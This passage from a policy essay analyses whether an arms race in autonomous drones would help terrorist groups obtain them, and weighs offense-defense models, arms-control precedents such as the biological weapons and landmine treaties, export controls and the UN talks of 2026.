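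Strictly speaking, this damage falls outside q(1 − e), because jamming the pilot's signal never worked against a fully autonomous weapon. The race matters here because it gives autonomous weapons to some groups that would otherwise have used piloted drones. A fuller calculation would count both kinds. Suppose that small groups have a 30 per cent chance a year of obtaining drones, with or without a race. Without a race, they have a 10 per cent chance of obtaining autonomous drones and a 20 per cent chance of obtaining piloted ones; with a race, each chance is 15 per cent. Defences stop half of an autonomous attack but 80 per cent of a piloted one, because jamming works against piloted drones. If either kind of attack would kill 100 people unopposed, the expected toll is nine deaths a year without the race and 10.5 with it.

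The race then raises the toll by about 17 per cent, not 50, because some of the groups would otherwise have attacked with drones that were easier to stop. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of autonomy, since a cell with few pilots could not launch as large a piloted attack. Still, counting only autonomous weapons overstates the effect of racing if some of the groups that obtain them would otherwise have used other weapons.

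### Why growing investment can favour attackers first

The result of a fight can change even if attackers and defenders increase their efforts at the same rate. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and the search for software flaws, and found that increasing both sides' investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

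In their invasion model, an attacker can strike a border at any of, say, ten points. The defender doesn't know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops, but only a limited number can usefully fight at one point, and it needs more than twice the defender's force there to break through. Call that limit one unit of troops. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through. With four units each, the amount falls back to 0.8, and with five, no troops get through.

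When both sides have small forces, the attacker gains by exploiting thinly held points, which the defender can fill once forces are large enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border. Germany went round them in 1940, but France might have been able to close the gap if both countries had spent twice as much.

The pattern does not hold for every weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it where attackers can at first exploit gaps, a fully defended point is nearly impossible to attack, and the defender can eventually cover every point. They doubt that a warship can ever cover every approach with interceptor missiles, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target and each side fires ten missiles, two reach the ship on average. If each side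 fires 100, twenty do.

Defensive drones have a better chance of filling the gaps, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that large defensive swarms would eventually win. When they wrote, the only military swarms known to be in development carried no weapons. Kempkey and colleagues report that by 2025 Ukrainian soldiers were using software that lets one person pick a target while a group of drones coordinates the strike. These groups were much smaller than the swarms Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss.

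*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates a fight between two swarms and finds that when the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a threshold, the attacking swarm fights as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The exact figures apply only to the simulated scenario, but the result suggests that a government could buy many cheap interceptors and still get little protection if their range is too short.

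Garfinkel and Dafoe left terrorism for later work, but their invasion model can be roughly applied to soft targets. A country might have 10,000 crowded places to defend instead of ten border points, against a cell with one unit of force. To keep the cell out everywhere, the government would need half a unit of defence in each place, or 5,000 units in total. If it had 1,000 units and spread them evenly, the defences in each place would stop only a fifth of the attack. It could instead protect 2,000 places fully and leave the other 8,000 open.

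Soft targets are therefore at the low end of the curve, where extra investment on both sides helps the attacker. Governments could spend heavily for a long time before further investment on both sides began to favour defence. The comparison isn't exact, because a cell's resources don't grow in step with those of the state it attacks. If only the government spends more, e rises steadily even at the low end. The attacker gains only if its own means grow too, and an arms race could cause this by making drones cheaper or letting one person launch more of them.

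Defences that work before an attack starts don't need to cover every place. Police who uncover a plot protect all 10,000 places at once, and so do controls on explosives. A government worried about soft targets would probably gain more from these early defences than from spreading counter-drone equipment thinly across the country, at least until the equipment becomes very cheap.

### What governments and groups expect

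The actual strength of defences determines how many drones get through. Expected strength can affect q, because people decide what to build, sell, guard and buy before anybody knows how well the defences will work, and they often guess wrong. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effects of larger numbers are easier to predict than the effects of a new kind of weapon, but a small drone that picks its own target is both new and likely to come in large numbers.

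The effect of drones on a battlefield is also a poor guide to their effect in a city. Kempkey and colleagues point out that cheap drones have arguably strengthened the defence in Ukraine, because they have made massed tank attacks ruinously expensive. But a terrorist can use the same drones to attack a crowd, which has no trenches or drones to protect it. A government that regards small drones as defensive weapons might therefore worry too little about their spread.

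Theorists disagree about how the expected strength of defences affects how many weapons states build. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, so both states can arm lightly. They arm heavily when attackers have a moderate advantage. On this account, confidence in defences could slow an arms race. But an army may also respond to good defences by buying more drones so that enough get through. Russia sent larger barrages against Ukraine while Ukraine was stopping most of Russia's long-range drones.

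Expectations about defences have a simpler effect on sales and storage. A government that thinks its police can stop a stolen drone has less reason to refuse a suspect buyer, pay for secure storage or insist on an electronic lock. If it thinks nothing can stop the drone, it will worry much more about losing even one crate of them.

Armies in a hurry may loosen their controls on weapons however strong they expect defences to be. Hegseth's memorandum calls for the "rapid proliferation" of small drones to every unit that can use them, and promises low-cost, expendable drones to every squad by the end of 2026. It also tells the services to account for small drones as consumable goods, not durable property. The change had a practical reason: some soldiers hesitated to fly small drones because losing one would probably lead to an investigation, Breaking Defense reported in 2024. But such an investigation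 might also reveal that somebody had sold the drone.

Drones classed as consumable may still be guarded, since armies also treat ammunition as consumable but count it and lock it up. The new rule also covers unarmed drones, whose loss would matter less. The policy applies to cheap drones, but the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* also describes plans for a smaller number of costly unmanned combat vehicles. A small group would have little use for those, but it could use the cheap drones, which the army now has less reason to track individually.

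A small group that expects defences to defeat its drones will probably use guns or a vehicle instead, even if the defences would have failed. Officials who claim they can stop any drone may therefore deter some groups, while footage of drones getting past an army may encourage others. This gives governments an interest in sounding more confident than they are, which is risky if their own planners believe the claims.

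### When expectations prove right or wrong

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments build, sell and store drones freely when they expect strong defences, so q is 15 per cent. When they expect weak defences, they sell to fewer buyers and guard their stocks better, so q is 10 per cent. Strong defences stop 80 per cent of an attack and weak ones stop 30 per cent. As before, an attack that met no defences would kill 100 people. The table shows the average number of deaths a year.

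| | Defences prove strong | Defences prove weak |
|---|---|---|
| Governments expected strong defences | 3 | 10.5 |
| Governments expected weak defences | 2 | 7 |

If governments expect strong defences and are right, their freer policy leads to one extra death a year. Many people would accept that in return for better-armed soldiers. Groups might also learn from failed attacks that drones are a poor choice, which would lower q over time.

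Governments that expect weak defences suffer the least harm from small groups if defences turn out to be strong. But they have given up sales, spent money on locks and guards they hardly needed, and perhaps sent soldiers to fight without enough drones.

If they expect weak defences and are right, seven people still die each year, because caution about military stocks does not affect drones that a group builds from civilian parts. Their pessimism may have another benefit that the table omits, since a government that expects drones to get through has reason to spend more on policing, shelters and emergency care, and some of that spending would raise e.

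The worst result comes when governments trust defences that turn out to be weak. In this example, confidence leads to one more death a year than caution if defences are strong, and 3.5 more if they are weak. A government that thought the two equally likely would expect its confidence to lead to 2.25 more deaths a year, and would have to weigh these deaths against whatever it gained from building and selling more freely.

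Overconfidence is also the hardest of these errors to notice, because a year without attacks looks the same whether defences worked or nobody tried to attack, as with the World Cup. Officials may therefore keep trusting a weak defence until an attack gets through, while factories produce more weapons each year.

By then the weapons are difficult to take back, as governments found with shoulder-fired missiles. Drones may not last as long as those missiles, since their batteries wear out and a current design may be useless against an army a year later. But an old drone can still be dangerous to a crowd with no defences. Software that picks targets does not wear out, and a government can't recall the copies once it has leaked.

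Better defences also take a long time to arrive, as the American work on laser and microwave weapons shows. A government that has been too cautious can correct its mistake faster by ordering more drones, since factories that already make them can deliver within months. A government without such factories may have to wait longer, as the slow American deliveries of 2026 suggest.

The example may be wrong to assume that governments will hold back if they expect defences to be weak. Many international relations theorists think states arm faster when they believe attackers have the advantage, because each feels more threatened by the others, though Garfinkel and Dafoe note that others dispute this. If states do arm faster, pessimism about defences could lead to more drones, and q might be 15 per cent or more in both rows. The effect of pessimism would then depend on which targets governments thought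 were poorly defended. An army that doubts it can protect its bases will probably buy more drones, while a government that doubts it can protect its markets has a reason to guard the drones it already has.

Too much caution can also do permanent damage. A country that builds too few drones and then loses a war may never recover, so a government with a hostile neighbour could reasonably accept a higher risk from small groups to have enough drones at the front.

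## Whether restraint by the major powers would keep these weapons from small groups

If an arms race helps small groups obtain autonomous weapons, restraint by the major powers should make it harder for them. The closest precedent is President Nixon's announcement on 25 November 1969 that the United States would destroy its stocks of biological weapons and confine its biological research to defence, without waiting for other countries to do the same.

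Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had opposed biological weapons since 1963, when he worked for the US government's arms control agency. By his own account, an officer at Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, told him that they would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson came to see this as a reason not to develop them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford. If it found a cheap way to kill a city's population, poorer states and eventually small groups could copy it, and the United States would lose much of its advantage. In 1969 he made this case to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague.

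In a typical arms race, each side gains by building a weapon whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Meselson's argument implies that some weapons are different. Suppose each power that builds a weapon gains 2 points of security, takes 2 from its rival, and lowers the security of both by 3 because weaker enemies copy the weapon. Building it leaves a power 1 point worse off (2 − 3), so it should stop even if its rival carries on. If the builder instead gained 5 points and took 5 from its rival, each power would come out 2 ahead by building the weapon (5 − 3), but if both built it, each would end up 6 points worse off (5 − 5 − 3 − 3). To avoid that, they would need an agreement that both trusted.

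Biological weapons were closer to the first case. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and American commanders could threaten nuclear retaliation without them. Attack drones are probably closer to the second, since armies in Ukraine use them every day.

### What the 1972 convention achieved

Nixon's decision helped make a treaty possible. Britain had already drafted one, and in 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such weapons and requires them to ban the same activities on their territory, but it has no inspectors.

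The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson himself found this explanation plausible until a team he led in the early 1990s traced the deaths to the plant.

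The convention may have helped to keep biological weapons from small groups even though it failed to stop the Soviet Union from cheating. A government that hides a programme can't advertise its weapons or sell them openly, so a secret programme probably spreads them less than an open race would. Nobody has shown that a small group ever obtained a Soviet biological weapon. But the risk outlasted the programme, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid for civilian research partly so that its weapons scientists would not sell what they knew.

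Biological weapons are also hard to make and use, so small groups might have failed even without a treaty. Aum Shinrikyo tried for years and killed nobody with them. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory had sent them, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the danger came from defensive research, which the convention allows.

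### Why drones are harder to give up

Pathogens developed as weapons had no civilian market, so when the American biological weapons programme closed, no other customers kept its production lines running or paid for better versions. If every army stopped buying drones, however, shops would still sell quadcopters to film-makers and farmers, and civilian programmers would go on improving the software that lets a drone follow a person.

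Restraint by one power would also do less to keep prices up. The Pentagon plans to buy 340,000 drones over two years, and Ukraine makes that many in less than two weeks. In 1969 the United States had one of the most advanced biological weapons programmes in the world, so by holding back it could at least avoid showing others what was possible, whereas with cheap drones it is following other countries.

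The comparison works better for the palm-sized drone in *Slaughterbots*. No civilian customer needs a tiny drone that carries explosives and hunts people, and no army is known to have stockpiled them. A major power that developed and mass-produced the drone would be doing what Meselson warned against: spending money to make mass killing cheap, which would benefit its enemies.

Many of the laboratories and microbes that could be used to make biological weapons also serve medicine, so the convention bans microbes and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Under a similar rule for drones, a buyer could get five quadcopters without explanation, but it would be reasonable to question someone who wanted 50,000.

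### Whether landmines are the better comparison

In the forum exchange under *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Bogosian suggested studying the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. He regarded mines as technically a class of autonomous weapon. Aguirre replied that the mine ban was good but the wrong analogy, and that the Biological Weapons Convention was more apt. This fits his view that some autonomous weapons, unlike mines, are weapons of mass destruction.

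Mines have more in common with the drones armies are buying now. Both are cheap and useful to soldiers, many countries have made them, and armed groups can build their own. More than 160 states joined the Ottawa Treaty, although the United States, Russia and China did not. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Campaigners want to repeat this with autonomous weapons. After talks on those weapons failed in December 2021, Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* described the idea that willing states could agree first and then press the others, as had largely worked with mines.

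The mine ban reduced the supply of factory-made mines, but armed groups went on making improvised ones, which have caused a large share of recorded casualties in recent years. A similar ban on autonomous weapons might therefore cut off much of the supply of ready-made weapons to small groups without stopping them from building their own.

The mine ban has also weakened under military pressure. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments find it easier to give up a weapon they never much wanted, which suggests that a ban on palm-sized drones would last longer than a ban on every attack drone that picks its own targets.

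### A ban on weapons that target people

Most proposals for a ban cover only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit those whose effects users cannot predict and those designed or used to target people directly, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots proposes similar bans and restrictions on the rest, Anews reported. Aguirre would start with weapons that are easy to abuse and give major powers little real advantage, and he puts "slaughterbots" first.

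In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued that protecting the right to life requires states to reduce the proliferation of potentially lethal weapons for unauthorised use. He thinks prohibiting autonomous weapons aimed at people would be the most effective way to do this.

One objection to a ban is that it binds states, while a terrorist planning a murder is already breaking the law. Supporters answer that the purpose is to cut off supply. A state that joined would have to stop its own factories from making the weapons, and if the treaty followed the Biological Weapons Convention, the state would also have to pass criminal laws covering companies and private citizens. Police could then arrest someone for building the weapon before he used it. The Swiss organisation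 Geneva Call has also persuaded dozens of armed movements to promise not to use anti-personnel mines, though movements that want recognition have a reason to sign that a terrorist cell lacks.

Russell adds that it makes no sense to stop non-state groups from building their own weapons while manufacturers can supply finished ones. His example is the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone whose maker claimed it could hit targets autonomously and recognise faces. He writes that, according to the UN, non-state forces received Kargus and used them in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. The case supports his point, but it also gives a reason to doubt that binding rules would work, because the embargo did not stop the deliveries.

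A ban on weapons that target people would also leave most of the arms race unrestricted. Armies could keep buying autonomous drones to destroy vehicles and buildings, and those purchases would still lower prices and add to stockpiles. One forum commenter asked why a weapon designed for military vehicles could not also attack civilian ones. Aguirre replied that people mostly use anti-tank weapons on tanks. This is a fair description of armies, but a group that stole such a weapon might choose other targets. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was searching for objects such as propane tanks, so a ban limited to weapons designed to target people might not have covered it.

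In 2020 Aguirre thought the United States would lose little by accepting a ban, because piloted small drones would offer most of the same advantages unless an enemy could block their signal, which he considered rare. Jamming is no longer rare in Ukraine, so the United States would now give up more military advantage by accepting a ban. But a ban would still allow software that only keeps a drone on a target its pilot has chosen, and this software gives armies much of the resistance to jamming that they want.

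Compliance is also hard to check. Another commenter noted that a state could probably work on these weapons in secret more easily than on nuclear or chemical ones. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update may turn the first into the second. Armies that distrust each other may therefore refuse to give up much. But the Soviet case suggests that secret cheating would pose less danger of arming small groups than open production for export.

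### Defences that need autonomy

Autonomous interceptors may be the best way to stop large numbers of drones, since people can't pick out and engage hundreds of targets in a few minutes. A ban on all autonomous weapons could slow the development of these interceptors and leave cities more exposed to groups that ignored the ban.

Leading advocates do not want such a ban. Aguirre would generally allow automated defences against missiles and other unmanned objects, and wrote that he knew of no attempt to prohibit the automatic defences on ships. The December 2025 draft from the UN's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, would prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but would let states keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, provided they destroyed them when they were no longer needed.

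These exceptions carry risks. Aguirre noted that a non-lethal autonomous weapon could be fairly easy to make lethal, since the same software would run on different hardware. Banned weapons kept in a laboratory for tests could also leak, as the anthrax letters suggest. Still, a few test weapons would be less dangerous than stockpiles that an army planned to use.

A ban might also reduce spending on defences. Aguirre hoped that attention to the danger would lead armies to invest in countermeasures, even against prohibited weapons. A commenter pointed out that people would be less willing to pay for these if a treaty limited the threat, and Aguirre agreed that this was probably true. In the earlier formula, a ban would lower q, the chance that a small group obtains the weapons, but might also lower e, the share of an attack that defences stop. If q fell from 15 to 10 per cent while e fell from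 60 to 40 per cent, the expected toll would not change. Defences seem unlikely to weaken that much, because armies would still face piloted drones and vehicle-hunting ones, and would keep paying to stop them.

### Export controls

Export controls need agreement from fewer countries than a worldwide ban, because they bind only those that sell weapons and parts. Governments have used them for drones since the late 1980s, when the leading industrial democracies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its members promise to be especially reluctant to sell systems that can carry half a tonne for 300 kilometres. That threshold suits missiles and large drones, but a weapon that a small group could carry falls far below it.

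Controls also fail when some sellers don't take part, as the growth of Turkish and Chinese drone sales suggests. If the United States alone refused to export small autonomous weapons, buyers would probably turn to other countries, so American sales would fall more than the number of weapons in circulation.

Parts are harder to control than finished weapons. In 2023 China restricted exports of some drones and components and prohibited the export of civilian drones for military use, yet Chinese electronics turn up in most Russian drones. This doesn't prove that controls would fail against a small group, because a state at war can use front companies and pay high prices. But a small group needs so few parts that it can buy them as an ordinary customer, often without any export taking place.

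Even a strict rule on sales would not stop a sponsor that wanted to arm its allies. The UN has banned arms supplies to the Houthis since 2015, and Iran has supplied them anyway. Controls could do more to prevent careless sales. If sellers refused to supply countries that guard their depots badly or have passed weapons on before, fewer stocks would be at risk when a government fell. Controls could also require built-in locks, as RAND proposed in 2007.

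### Russell's measures for civilian products

In his 2022 article, Russell concedes that there is no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers of autonomous weapons at home. A treaty also cannot recall code that is already public. Because he expects the software to spread, he thinks the only plausible countermeasure is to control the physical drones, focusing on very large numbers of them.

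He expects small numbers of weapons, piloted or autonomous, to raise the deaths in an atrocity from tens to hundreds. He expects swarms to kill tens of thousands of people and eventually millions. When he wrote, companies were already flying more than 3,000 centrally controlled drones in light displays. He thinks special-purpose chips could lead to autonomous weapons only a few centimetres across, and that a million of them could fit in a shipping container.

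Russell would require makers of civilian drones to verify their customers' identities, build in limits on where the drones can fly and add a hardware switch that can disable them. Intelligence agencies would watch for people who stockpile parts or set up assembly lines. Professional societies for computer scientists and engineers would forbid members from writing software that can choose to kill people. Armies would build their piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that a software change could not make them autonomous.

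His precedents are the rules on nuclear material, which limit how much uranium a person in the United States may buy, and the international checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. But uranium has few buyers, and millions of people own drones. Industrial chemicals are a closer match to drones, because factories use them lawfully in huge quantities and inspectors concentrate on the large users.

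The measures would work best against very large attacks, which Russell fears most. Few civilian customers would order 2,000 drones, the number needed to kill 1,000 people by Aguirre's figures, so customer checks could alert the police to such an order. A cell that ordered twenty would look like any other customer. Scharre, who doubts that small groups can launch very large attacks, might see little benefit in rules to prevent them. But the rules would be little burden on ordinary buyers if they applied only to large orders.

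Manufacturers have less reason to accept flight limits and switches, because customers may prefer a drone without them. Groups can also assemble drones from motors and chips that are used in many other products. The measures therefore need the cooperation of the countries that make most of the parts, above all China. Where groups build their own weapons, China's restraint would matter more than that of the United States.

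Russell presents controls on civilian products as an addition to a treaty that would stop arms makers from supplying finished weapons. With the treaty alone, small groups could still build their own weapons from those products. Most cells have no access to a state's weapons, so the controls might be worth having even without a treaty.

### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

The Geneva talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a rulebook, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a one-year timeline.

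The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of experts will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

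In September, Russia's delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could make it easier to respect the laws of war, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes to the experts' text and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Turkey, which has made most of the recent sales of armed drones, said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript. Although Ukraine depends on drones for its survival, it was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

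Support is much stronger in the UN General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto, though its resolutions on these weapons are not binding. The Assembly adopted its 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3 and its 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China and Iran were among the nine that abstained.

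The New York texts address the spread of weapons to non-state groups more directly than the Geneva draft. In 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee was concerned about proliferation to non-state actors, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2024 resolution added "unauthorised recipients", as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports, and the committee kept the phrase the next year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Human Rights Watch thought earlier discussions had overlooked proliferation and the risk of an arms race, and argued that the Assembly could give them more attention.

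The Geneva draft of December 2025 did not mention terrorists or non-state groups by name. It would have barred states from transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully, but not weapons with some lawful use, whoever the buyer was. Some other measures could have helped indirectly. States would have had to suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, and were to make sure the weapons could be deactivated in time or would destroy or disable themselves. The draft was mainly about the laws of war, which apply to an armed movement in a civil war but usually not to a cell that attacks a city in peacetime.

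If the Geneva talks fail again in 2028, willing states could write their own treaty, as they did with landmines. Most of the large producers would probably stay out at first. The treaty could still shrink the market if enough of the 40 countries that have recently bought armed drones joined and stopped buying the prohibited kinds. It would do little to stop a sponsor such as Iran, which could stay out and keep arming its allies.
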